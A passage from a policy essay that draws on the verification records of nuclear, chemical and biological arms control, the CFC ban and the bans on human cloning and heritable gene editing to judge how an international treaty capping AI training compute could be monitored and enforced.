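Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that treaties concentrate on nuclear material because obtaining it is the hardest step in making a bomb, while design and assembly are relatively simple. The material is also rare and radioactive, so inspectors can track it unusually easily. But centrifuges that enrich uranium for a power station can be rearranged to enrich it for a bomb, much as chips that run AI models for customers can be switched to training.

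### How safeguards work

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. It recognised five nuclear-armed states, and every other member promises not to make nuclear weapons. Those members also accept safeguards, the checks that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out. Each government declares how much nuclear material it has and where, leaving out mines and ore mills, and each plant keeps accounts. Inspectors then calculate:

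material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The difference between the amount of nuclear material a plant has on record and the amount it measures is rarely zero, because some material sticks to pipes and every measurement has an error. If a plant handled 800 kg of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1%, inspectors could not rule out the loss of 8 kg.

The IAEA defines a significant quantity of plutonium as 8 kg, roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. For uranium, the figure is 25 kg of uranium-235 if the uranium is highly enriched (20% or more) and 75 kg if it is less enriched. Critics think these figures are too high. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, has proposed cutting the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth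 of their current values, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*.

Inspectors also have to notice that material has been diverted before it can be used. The IAEA estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb, and sets timeliness goals for detecting a diversion. The goals below come from its 2001 glossary and apply where the agency has not yet ruled out secret nuclear activities.

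| Material | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxides and other pure compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

A state that already has weapons-usable uranium or plutonium metal could make the parts for a bomb before the next monthly check, although it would still have to assemble them.

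A compute treaty with a low ceiling would need much more frequent checks than one with a high ceiling. A data centre with a million H100s, running at 40% utilisation, would pass the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in 42 minutes, so inspectors would have to watch it continuously. The same site would take 29 days to reach 10^27 FLOP, so monthly checks would be almost frequent enough for a ceiling at that level.

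### Tape measures and random samples

Much of the inspectors' equipment is simple. They count items, measure them with tape measures and tip cans to judge their weight. They also use radiation detectors, cameras and seals that show whether anyone has opened a container.

A cheat can take a lot of material from a few containers or a little from many. Inspectors guard against the first with quick, rough checks of many containers, and against the second with precise measurements of a random sample. In a large store, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered container is about:

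chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share altered)^(number checked)

If someone has tampered with 5% of the containers, checking 45 gives a 90% chance of finding at least one that was tampered with. The IAEA uses 90% when it wants a high probability of detection and 20% when a low probability is enough.

Random sampling would work for chips too. Suppose the owner of a million-chip site had replaced 320 chips with dummies and moved the real ones elsewhere, where they could pass 10^24 FLOP in three months. Inspectors would have to test about 7,200 chips for a 90% chance of finding at least one dummy. They could do that in a reasonable time if each chip could prove its identity electronically, but opening the hardware to check by hand would be laborious.

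In one recent year, IAEA inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field and checked over 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. The number of data centres above 10 megawatts is probably similar to the number of facilities they checked. There may be 7 to 20 times as many data centres above 0.1 megawatts, the size that could hold 100 H100s.

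Nuclear inspections are cheap. Baker puts the IAEA's verification budget for 2022 at about $150 million, or 0.02% of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest in 2026. His rough calculations suggest that inspecting large AI data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections do, or less, so cost is a poor reason for weak inspections, at least at large sites.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

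In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor. Iraq then spent most of the decade secretly trying to enrich uranium. IAEA inspectors regularly visited the declared reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, while engineers worked on the secret programme in other buildings on the same site.

Iraq's nuclear weapons programme became known only after the country lost the Gulf War in 1991, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider access. That June, inspectors photographed a convoy of lorries carrying off enrichment equipment. They then dismantled the programme. Baker judges that Iraq had nearly made nuclear weapons.

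The inspectors had missed it because their system was built to check declared plants. According to explanations Baker collected from experts, the negotiators had expected intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants, and thought most states would find it too difficult to produce their own material from start to finish. Concern for national sovereignty also played a part. Two of the four AI drafts leave the same gap for hidden chips.

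The IAEA began strengthening its system in 1993 and adopted the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that accepts the protocol must also report things such as its centrifuge factories, its uranium mines and other buildings on nuclear sites. Inspectors can visit these at 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to go almost anywhere else in the country and wipe surfaces to collect stray particles of uranium or plutonium. But the protocol is voluntary, and many states had not adopted it when Baker wrote.

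Even with the protocol, inspectors need to know where to look. Baker concludes that tips from national intelligence agencies are irreplaceable, because the IAEA has no comparable method for finding secret plants. The IAEA is also slow to reach conclusions. For 2021, it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with the protocol in force had undeclared nuclear activities.

The Additional Protocol came 29 years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A similar gap in a compute treaty would need to be fixed sooner, because the number of chips needed for a dangerous model might fall a great deal in that time.

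### North Korea

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and accepted full safeguards in 1992. It admitted separating a small amount of plutonium, but within months the first inspections showed that it had lied and had processed more than it claimed.

North Korea refused to let inspectors visit two suspected waste sites and threatened to leave the treaty. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its known plutonium production but collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested its first bomb in October 2006. A worldwide network of sensors detected that test and the five that followed.

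The accounting worked very well, but North Korea still had a bomb 14 years later. A compute treaty would face the same danger if a member left with its chips, and that member could need much less time. North Korea tested its bomb less than four years after withdrawing, while a country with 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in ten months.

### Natanz and Fordow

Iran built a mostly underground enrichment plant at Natanz without telling the IAEA. An exiled opposition group revealed it in August 2002, about two years after construction began. Iran argued that it did not yet have to declare the plant because no nuclear material had arrived. It let inspectors in and suspended enrichment, but resumed in 2006, and UN sanctions followed.

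By then Iran was probably already building a second plant, at Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. Iran told the IAEA about Fordow in September 2009. Days later the American, British and French leaders announced that their intelligence services had been watching the site for some time. The plant had stayed out of the inspectors' sight for roughly three years. More sanctions followed, and then a 2015 agreement that limited Iran's enrichment to 3.67%.

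The United States left that agreement in 2018, and Iran later expanded its programme. While Iran was still applying the Additional Protocol, inspectors sampled three suspected sites, having learned of at least some of them from other governments. They found man-made uranium particles at all three, which Iran struggled to explain. Baker counts this as a success for the protocol, though inspectors could not establish exactly what Iran had been doing.

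### Losing track of a known stockpile

Until June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian sites almost daily. That month, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites, and Iran stopped admitting inspectors to most of those sites. In November 2026, the agency still could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. At 60% enrichment, that is about ten "significant quantities", the IAEA's unit for roughly the amount of material that could make one bomb.

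Iran's stockpile probably survived the attacks, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* reports that satellite images showed regular traffic near a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran kept enriched material, but the images cannot replace a visit. A joint statement by four Western governments, the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), says Iran has also declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, without giving the IAEA its precise location.

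The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026 for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Two months later, inspectors had returned only to the Bushehr power station.

The Iranian case suggests that a chip registry could quickly become unreliable if inspectors lost access. Inspectors knew how much uranium Iran had to within a fraction of a kilogram, but their figures went out of date as soon as they lost access. Chips would be no harder to move than uranium. A lorry can carry several hundred, and chips hidden in an ordinary building would give off no radiation to help inspectors find them.

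### How many countries got the bomb?

Baker cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while they were non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. None is known to have acquired a bomb while still a member, although North Korea did so after leaving the treaty.

Inspectors deserve only part of the credit for this. They missed Libya's secret work, which Libya gave up in 2003 after the United States and its allies intercepted a shipment of centrifuge parts. South Korea abandoned its programme largely because of American pressure. South Africa built six bombs while outside the treaty, then dismantled them before joining in 1991.

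In 2007, Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in Syria, and several years later the IAEA concluded that it had very likely been a nuclear reactor. Syria's own statements helped the inspectors. Syria said it had bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that blocks radiation, for hospital treatment rooms, but the shipping papers listed its purpose as filtering acid. Baker uses this case to show that compulsory declarations are useful even when a government lies, because a detailed lie is easier to disprove.

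No state is known to have built a secret plant for making nuclear material while under the Additional Protocol. That is encouraging, but hardly any state with the protocol is known to have sought a bomb, so its stronger safeguards have barely been tested. The record would also miss any secret plant that was never discovered. Baker doubts there are many such cases, because a country that wants a bomb for deterrence or prestige has to let others know it has one.

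This last argument may not apply to AGI. A government could use an AGI for research, hacking or military planning for years without telling anyone, and sensors would have no test explosion to detect.

### Three inspections or seven?

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that neither number came from technical experts. Both were political judgements that weighed how much doubt a government could tolerate against its fear of spies.

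The two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work, and they never agreed on a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. Both countries kept testing underground for more than 25 years.

A treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned underground nuclear tests above a certain size. In 1996 negotiators completed a ban on all nuclear tests, but it has not entered into force because several of the countries that must ratify it have not. The sensor network built to monitor the ban already works, and signatories are generally thought to have complied.

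The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty left out underground tests because they were hard to verify, and negotiators over AI could make a similar compromise. They might ban the training of huge new models but leave out reinforcement learning on existing ones, because inspectors can't yet distinguish it from ordinary use. They might also set the compute ceiling at the lowest level they can check, even if the danger begins well below it. The 1963 treaty was still worth having, since it ended most of the radioactive fallout. But advocates of an AGI ban fear that a single forbidden training run could cause an irreversible accident, a risk that leaving out underground tests did not create.

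### Comparing them feature by feature

The table compares nuclear weapons with an AGI built by today's methods. The cost given for AI is the price of the chip time for one training run at the ceilings in the four drafts.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | AGI | Easier to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, in a roughly fixed amount | AI chips, in an amount that falls as methods improve | Nuclear material |
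| Few suppliers | Several countries enrich uranium | One foundry makes about 90% of the most advanced processors | New chips |
| Large plants | Iran and Iraq hid theirs for years | Hard to hide above 10,000 H100s, easy at 100 | Depends on the ceiling |
| High cost | Billions of dollars for a programme like Iraq's | $1.4 million to $1.4 billion | Nuclear material, unless the ceiling is high |
| Civilian use | Power, medicine and research | Search, advertising, chatbots and much else | Nuclear material |
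| Copying the finished product | Each bomb needs its own material | Anyone with the file can copy it | Nuclear material |

### Where chips are easier

Chip production is more concentrated than any stage of the nuclear supply chain. Many countries have uranium in the ground, and Iran, Pakistan and North Korea all learned to enrich it despite opposition from much richer states. No country has yet mass-produced frontier AI chips without machines from ASML.

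Arms control offers a precedent for monitoring chip factories. The United States and the Soviet Union posted teams of 30 monitors outside a few of each other's missile plants. The teams stayed outside and checked everything leaving that was large enough to hold a banned missile. According to Baker, the two countries later ended the practice, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful. Chips are also much smaller than missiles, so inspectors would have to count them inside the factory as well.

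Chips also age, while plutonium-239 takes about 24,000 years to lose half its radioactivity. If a treaty stopped new chips from leaking out, a hidden stock would slowly wear out. Better methods would work against this:

strength of a hidden stock = chips still working × efficiency of the best methods

Suppose that half the hidden chips failed every five years, which is a guess, leaving a quarter after ten years. If the efficiency of AI methods tripled every year, it would rise about 59,000-fold in that time, and the lost chips would hardly matter. If a research ban cut the pace to a tenth, efficiency would triple only once in the decade, and the remaining chips could still do three-quarters as much as the original stock. Ageing would help inspectors only if efficiency improved by less than about 15% a year, which would take an extraordinarily successful research ban.

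### Where chips are harder

The IAEA calls material "direct use" if a state can make a bomb from it without enriching it further or putting it through a reactor. Fresh fuel for most power stations is not in this category, so a government that diverted it would still need months of difficult work to make a bomb. Chips have no such safe form, and businesses already own millions of them. A cluster can also be reused for another forbidden run, whereas a bomb uses up its plutonium.

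Nuclear material also leaves radioactive traces that help inspectors, an advantage they would not have with chips. In Iran, inspectors found particles after the work had stopped. If somebody removed 320 H100s and the cooling equipment from a warehouse, wiping the floor with a cloth would not show that the chips had been there.

The amount of fissile material needed for a bomb depends mostly on physics, and even the sharpest critics of the IAEA's figures want only a one-time correction. The agency sets its "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a bomb could be made, at 25 kg for uranium-235. If a bomb needed only a third as much uranium each year as the year before, that figure would fall to about 300 grams in four years, and the agency would have to inspect laboratories it now ignores. Compute inspectors would face the same problem if training efficiency kept tripling each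 year.

A more basic difficulty, raised in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), is that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can check against objective standards, while nobody has an equivalent way to detect that an AI system will do harm. A compute ceiling avoids this problem, but a FLOP count is a much rougher guide to danger than a weight of plutonium.

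Baker is more optimistic. He argues that if governments developed secure ways to check chips and started with a limited inspection system that they could expand, verifying AI could become no harder than the verification they have managed before. Nuclear verification expanded this way, from research reactors to all nuclear material and from medium-range missiles to long-range ones. But his argument covers only AI development that uses thousands of specialised chips.

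### No exemptions

The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China keep their weapons. The IAEA inspects only selected facilities in these five countries, under voluntary agreements, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and accept inspections only of specified items.

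Scher and colleagues argue that a halt to AI development has to cover every country. This would be fairer than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and smaller countries might find it easier to accept. But it would put the heaviest demands on the United States and China, which have the most to give up. The great powers mostly police other countries under the nuclear treaty, whereas under an AGI ban they would also be the countries most suspected of violations, and they would have to admit inspectors to some of their most valuable commercial and military sites.

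The closest precedent is the series of American–Soviet missile treaties, in which two hostile powers inspected each other. The first of these relied on satellites because the Soviets feared that inspectors would spy. Later ones allowed between 10 and 28 inspections a year, but only at declared sites. The treaties have a good record. Under the three with extensive inspections, there was only one serious allegation of secret cheating. The United States made it 26 years after the treaty concerned took effect, accusing Russia of developing a banned missile.

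These treaties allowed each side a large arsenal, however, so neither needed perfect verification. A country that hid 50 extra missiles gained little against a rival with more than enough to destroy it. Daley warns that an AI race may offer no such balance, because the winner might gain a lasting monopoly. Small gaps in verification could therefore matter more for chips than they did for missiles. Inspectors who missed 1% of the world's chips at the end of 2025 would have overlooked about 200,000 H100-equivalents, enough to train a model with 10^27 FLOP in five months.

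## What do the bans on chemical and biological weapons, CFCs and human cloning show?

Governments have also banned things that are much easier to hide than a uranium enrichment plant or a missile, such as nerve agents, which a chemical company's equipment can make, and edited human embryos, which take little more than a fertility laboratory. Four of these bans help us judge an AGI treaty, because the forbidden activities need anything from a large factory to a single room, and the ceilings in the draft AI treaties cover a similar range.

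Few international bans have included inspections. Apart from nuclear treaties, Baker counts only two major arms-control agreements since 1945 that required verification: the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe that its members have since abandoned.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and bans making, keeping and using chemical weapons. Members declare their stocks, then destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch. The United States destroyed the last munition in its declared stockpile in July 2023, at a plant in Kentucky. By then, according to the OPCW (2023), inspectors had verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes that members had declared. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remained outside the convention.

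Inspectors can count weapons awaiting destruction much as nuclear inspectors count plutonium. The chemical industry is harder, because it makes and uses so many substances for legitimate purposes. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, explains that inspectors there rely on spot checks and judgements of risk instead of strict accounts. (Trapp advised on the negotiations and then worked at the OPCW for 13 years.)

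The Chemical Weapons Convention's definition of a chemical weapon covers any toxic chemical, unless the owner has it for a permitted purpose and in a type and quantity that suit that purpose. The definition includes poisons that nobody has invented yet. Inspectors can't easily check what a chemical is for, so their routine visits are based on lists of particular chemicals.

An AGI treaty could combine the two in the same way, with a general ban on building superintelligence and numerical limits for inspectors to check. A developer who stayed just under the compute limit while trying to build a superintelligence would still be breaking the law. This would partly answer Hernández's objection that company lawyers will find the grey zones around any cap.

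### Syria's undeclared stocks

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 to avoid airstrikes after a chemical attack on the outskirts of Damascus, according to the Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). It declared 26 sites and about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and by 2014 other countries had shipped the chemicals out for destruction.

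Syria's declaration was false. UN and OPCW investigators repeatedly concluded that government forces had attacked people with sarin and chlorine, as L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* recounts, though Syria and Russia denied it. Inspectors listed 26 unresolved issues and had settled only seven by May 2026. They also had information pointing to more than 100 undeclared sites, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

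Inspectors began finding the weapons only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. In May 2026, with the new government's help, they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. In August they verified the destruction of 42 bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014, Ibrahim (2026) reported for the state news agency in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*. The Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR) says Syria added more facilities, munitions and storage sites to its declaration in June.

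Inspectors knew for more than a decade that Syria's declared figures were wrong, but they could not find the weapons until the government changed. Similarly, compute inspectors could learn from sales records that a country had more chips than it declared, but be unable to find them.

Even a cooperative government can lose undeclared items before inspectors reach them. In August 2025, weapons experts from the old regime told inspectors about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW asked the authorities to leave the cylinders in place until the area was safe to visit, but they were gone when inspectors arrived in January 2026. Officials said that the cylinders had been removed on 24 December and that a scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

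### Novichok and the unused right of inspection

In March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. The poison was a Novichok, one of the nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. Britain blamed Russia, which denies responsibility. Russia had finished destroying its declared chemical weapons less than six months earlier. A local woman died that summer after spraying herself from a discarded perfume bottle containing the same agent.

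Inspectors who verified the destruction of thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons had little chance of finding a few grams. Britain learned of the Novichok only because somebody used it. Five European governments likewise learned of another poison only through its use. In February 2026, they concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in prison in 2024, had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin originally found in a South American frog.

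The convention does offer a strong tool for this situation, the challenge inspection, which lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state. Scher notes that the host has no right to refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters majority. But no member has ever requested a challenge inspection.

Trapp thinks that governments feared the political risks and that a badly handled inspection could have damaged the mechanism. For Syria, the council created an even stronger version that it had no power to block, but nobody used that either. After Salisbury, Britain ran a criminal investigation and asked the OPCW to confirm the poison's identity. Britain hinted at an undeclared Russian programme but never formally pursued the matter at the OPCW. An inspection that found nothing would presumably have helped Russia claim innocence.

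When reports of chemical attacks came from Sudan's civil war, the OPCW's director-general told member states that its staff had no authority to act on their own initiative.

Scher and colleagues list challenge inspections as one way to find hidden chips, and Scher suggests adapting the idea into international search warrants. The history of the chemical weapons ban suggests that a right to demand inspections may be of little use if a government has to make a public accusation first. Inspections might work better if inspectors chose some sites at random, or if unexplained electricity use automatically triggered a visit.

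Most governments had good reasons to give up chemical weapons anyway. The stocks were dangerous to store, and gas works poorly against troops with masks and protective suits. The largest owners, the United States and Russia, also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and has no inspectors. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes it as relying on members' promises and on information they volunteer. A member that suspects another of cheating can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

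The Soviet Union broke the treaty on an enormous scale. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that made drugs and vaccines. According to Ken Alibek, its former deputy director, Biopreparat employed more than 30,000 people at about 40 sites, and the whole Soviet programme employed about 60,000. By his account, one plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have produced about 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year.

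Western intelligence agencies had suspicions but no proof. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, provided the decisive evidence after defecting to Britain in 1989. In 1992 Alibek left for the United States, and President Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed.

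MIRI's case against secret training networks relies on the difficulty of keeping tens of thousands of technicians quiet. Biopreparat employed that many people, yet 14 years passed between the treaty taking effect and Pasechnik's defection. The Soviet Union was an unusually closed country, however, and many staff knew only a cover story. Smartphones and commercial satellites would also make a secret programme harder to hide today. Still, Biopreparat shows that a large workforce can keep a secret for much longer than a training run takes.

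Alibek later said that he and his colleagues had believed the United States was cheating too. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, but the treaty gave the Soviet Union no way to check. Verification can therefore reduce cheating both by catching violators and by reassuring a government that its rival has stopped.

Purchase records helped to expose a smaller programme in Iraq, which had signed the treaty but did not ratify it until 1991. After the Gulf War, UN inspectors found that Iraq had imported far more growth medium, which is used to grow bacteria, than its hospitals could have used. A chip registry would give inspectors similar evidence.

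Negotiators spent more than six years on a protocol that would have added compulsory declarations, visits and investigations to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the convention still has no inspectors. The US government argued that the checks would not catch a determined cheat and would put the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories at risk. Both complaints had some merit, because a fermenter that makes vaccine can also make a weapon, and workers can clean it before an inspector arrives.

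Few members of the Biological Weapons Convention are known to have broken it. The US State Department has accused Russia and North Korea of keeping offensive programmes, which they deny. Germs act slowly and can infect the attacker's own side, so most armed forces had little use for them. But nobody knows how many small secret programmes there have been, and any list compiled before 1989 would have missed the Soviet programme.

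### CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that companies once used in refrigerators, aerosols and insulating foam. They damage the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. They later agreed to end almost all production, with a deadline of 2010 for developing countries.

Governments report their own figures for CFC production and trade. Scientists can check the total independently because CFCs mix through the whole atmosphere and last for decades. They can calculate global emissions using the concentration in the air and the known rate at which the gas breaks down.

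In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of CFC-11, used mainly in foam, had risen by about 25%, or roughly 13,000 tonnes a year, since 2012. Reported production was close to zero, and leaks from old foam and refrigerators could not easily explain the rise, so somebody was probably making more.

A second team found much of the source in 2019. Stations on the Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma had recorded spikes of CFC-11 when the wind blew from certain directions. The researchers used computer models of the winds to trace where the air had been, then worked out which pattern of emissions best fitted the measurements. Eastern China was emitting about 7,000 tonnes a year more than before 2013, mostly from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That rise explained 40–60% of the global increase.

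The method works only where stations are near enough to pick up the gas. Scientists have also used it on carbon tetrachloride, a raw material for CFC-11. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* describes two newer stations in Zhejiang that are more sensitive to emissions from eastern China than the one on Jeju. Much of the world has no stations close enough, which is one reason the rest of the CFC-11 increase was hard to trace.

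Air measurements and industry figures can also disagree even when no one is cheating. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* compares estimates for HCFC-141b, another foam gas. Air measurements put China's emissions at about 11,000 tonnes in 2019, while one projection from industry data had them peaking at 26,000 tonnes in 2018. Such projections depend on guesses about how quickly old products release their gas.

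Eighteen Chinese foam makers had meanwhile told investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, that they used CFC-11. They preferred it because it was cheaper than HCFC-141b, the legal substitute, whose production China was also cutting. The Chinese government inspected factories and prosecuted offenders. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had returned to roughly their level before the increase, and global emissions had dropped sharply.

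These companies were tempted to cheat because the substitute was expensive, but most others complied because doing so cost them little. In the late 1980s DuPont, the largest CFC maker, came to support the limits partly because it expected to sell the replacements. Refrigerators still worked with the new chemicals. Richer countries paid for poorer ones to convert their factories, and members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out.

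Under a ban, AGI would have only a partial substitute. The MIRI draft permits existing models and specialised systems, which may satisfy a hospital or a software company, but not a government that wants AGI because it expects AGI to be far more capable than anything it already has.

The monitoring has no close equivalent for AI either, because a training run releases nothing into the atmosphere that another country's sensors could collect and identify.

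### Human cloning and heritable gene editing

In 1996 Scottish researchers cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Dozens of countries have since banned the cloning of people, and many also ban heritable gene editing, which makes changes to an embryo's DNA that the resulting person could pass on to children. The UN General Assembly adopted a declaration against human cloning in 2005, but it isn't binding. The United States has no federal law banning human cloning outright, though it has restrictions that block heritable editing in practice.

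No international body inspects fertility clinics. Compliance with bans on human cloning depends on national regulators, ethics committees, journals that refuse to publish such work, and scientists who would shun anyone who did it.

He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, ignored all of them. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. A journalist had found records of the trial in a public register, and He had been preparing to publicise the work. Other scientists condemned him, and his university dismissed him. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan, about $430,000. China later made implanting edited or cloned human embryos a specific crime.

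Several scientists abroad knew of He Jiankui's plans, and at least one heard about the pregnancy months before the announcement. Some advised him against it, but none alerted the public. This is discouraging for an AI research ban that relies on colleagues to report violations, though rewards and a clear place to report might have persuaded these scientists to come forward. He's work also came to light mainly because he wanted credit for it, which somebody secretly training an AGI might not want.

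Nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human. Cloning is inefficient and risky. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and when Chinese scientists cloned monkeys from fetal cells, they implanted 79 embryos and got two live babies. There is also little demand for human cloning, because people who want a healthy child of their own can usually turn to ordinary fertility treatment and embryo screening.

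However, interest in heritable gene editing may be growing. In 2025 the American startup Preventive raised about $30 million to research whether it could be made safe. If heritable editing becomes safe enough to sell, the norm against it will be much harder to uphold than it was after He Jiankui's experiment.

### Comparing the four bans with AI training

AI training has two rows in the table because the lowest and highest proposed ceilings differ so much. The chip numbers are based on an assumed three-month training run.

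| Ban | Size of facility | Capable actors | Dual use | Detectable from afar? | Benefit to a violator | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | A factory for tonnes, a laboratory for an assassination | Most industrial states, some terrorist groups | High | Production rarely; attacks often | Terror, assassination, some military use | Declared stocks destroyed; Syria cheated, as did Russia by Western accounts |
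| Biological weapons | One building or dozens | Dozens of states | Very high | Hardly | Small for most states, large to Soviet planners | One vast violation, unproven until a defection |
| CFC-11 | A small factory | Many chemical companies | Low | Yes, where air stations are close enough | Cheaper foam | Production almost ended; a large violation found and reversed |
| Cloning and heritable editing | A fertility laboratory | Many laboratories for editing, few for cloning | High | No | Fame, perhaps fees later | Three edited children, no confirmed clone |
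| AI training above 10^24 FLOP | About 320 H100s | Thousands | Very high | Hardly | Unknown, possibly very large | No ban yet |
| AI training above 10^27 FLOP | About 320,000 H100s | About a dozen companies | Very high | Usually, unless disguised | Possibly enormous | No ban yet |

Under a low compute ceiling, AI training most resembles biological weapons. The equipment is ordinary, fits in one building and has many lawful uses, and the finished product is easy to copy. Under a high ceiling, it is closer to a large chemical arsenal, which inspectors can supervise once a government has declared it. A high ceiling also shares an advantage of the early CFC ban, in that a few companies control most production.

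AI research looks more like gene editing, in that few people have the skills to advance the field, they tend to know one another, and most of them care about their reputations.

The last two rows also differ from the others in what a violator might gain. How much that matters depends on which of the two main explanations for why bans hold one accepts.

### Did these bans hold because few people wanted what they forbade?

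Sceptics of an AGI ban can argue that governments and companies mostly give up things they don't need. The nuclear powers could do without nerve gas, refrigerator makers had substitutes for CFCs, and hardly anyone wanted a clone. The violations fit this account. Soviet planners expected biological weapons to be useful in a major war, Assad's forces used gas to drive people out of towns they were struggling to capture, and Chinese foam makers saved money by using banned CFCs. If this is a complete explanation, a ban on AGI would be hard to enforce, because few technologies have been expected to bring greater benefits to whoever gets them first.

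But it is hard to judge how useful a banned technology would have been, because the ban may have kept people from finding some of its uses. If more armies had kept working on biological weapons, they might have found better uses for them, and a legal cloning industry might have found customers. Chemical weapons were useful enough for the great powers to hold large stocks for most of the 20th century. In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), the political scientist Richard Price argued that the weapons' limited military value cannot by itself explain why armies so rarely used them, and that moral revulsion also played a part.

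Supporters of a ban can also point out that norms have worked with hardly any inspectors. Most members of the Biological Weapons Convention could probably have built a small arsenal without being caught, but apparently didn't. Thousands of scientists could edit an embryo, but only He Jiankui is known to have produced children from edited embryos. Even violators usually deny their violations, which suggests that they expect consequences if others find out.

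This is good evidence that a norm can restrain most people, but much weaker evidence that it can restrain everybody, since the Soviet Union signed the biological weapons treaty and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The norm was also easier to uphold in both cases because what it forbade had little value.

Expected benefit seems to predict fairly well who will break a ban, and norms help to explain why so few others follow. Neither shows whether a ban on AGI would hold, because people disagree about what AGI would do for its owner. If a government expected to lose control of a superintelligence, as Scher and colleagues do, it would see no advantage in building one, and the ban would resemble the one on cloning, with far more at stake. But a government confident of keeping control would see AGI as the greatest military and economic prize in history. The strength of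 a norm against AGI would therefore depend heavily on whether leaders believed the warnings about losing control, and every leader with enough chips to build it would have to believe them.

### When one violation is enough

The Montreal Protocol is widely regarded as a success even though factories in China broke it for years. The damage from CFCs depends on the total amount in the air, so a few thousand extra tonnes delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly. The ban on heritable gene editing still had a point after three gene-edited children were born, and Syria's chemical attacks did not undo the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons elsewhere.

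Advocates of an AGI ban fear that one success could be irreversible. If each capable actor has the same small chance of succeeding in any year, and the actors decide independently, then

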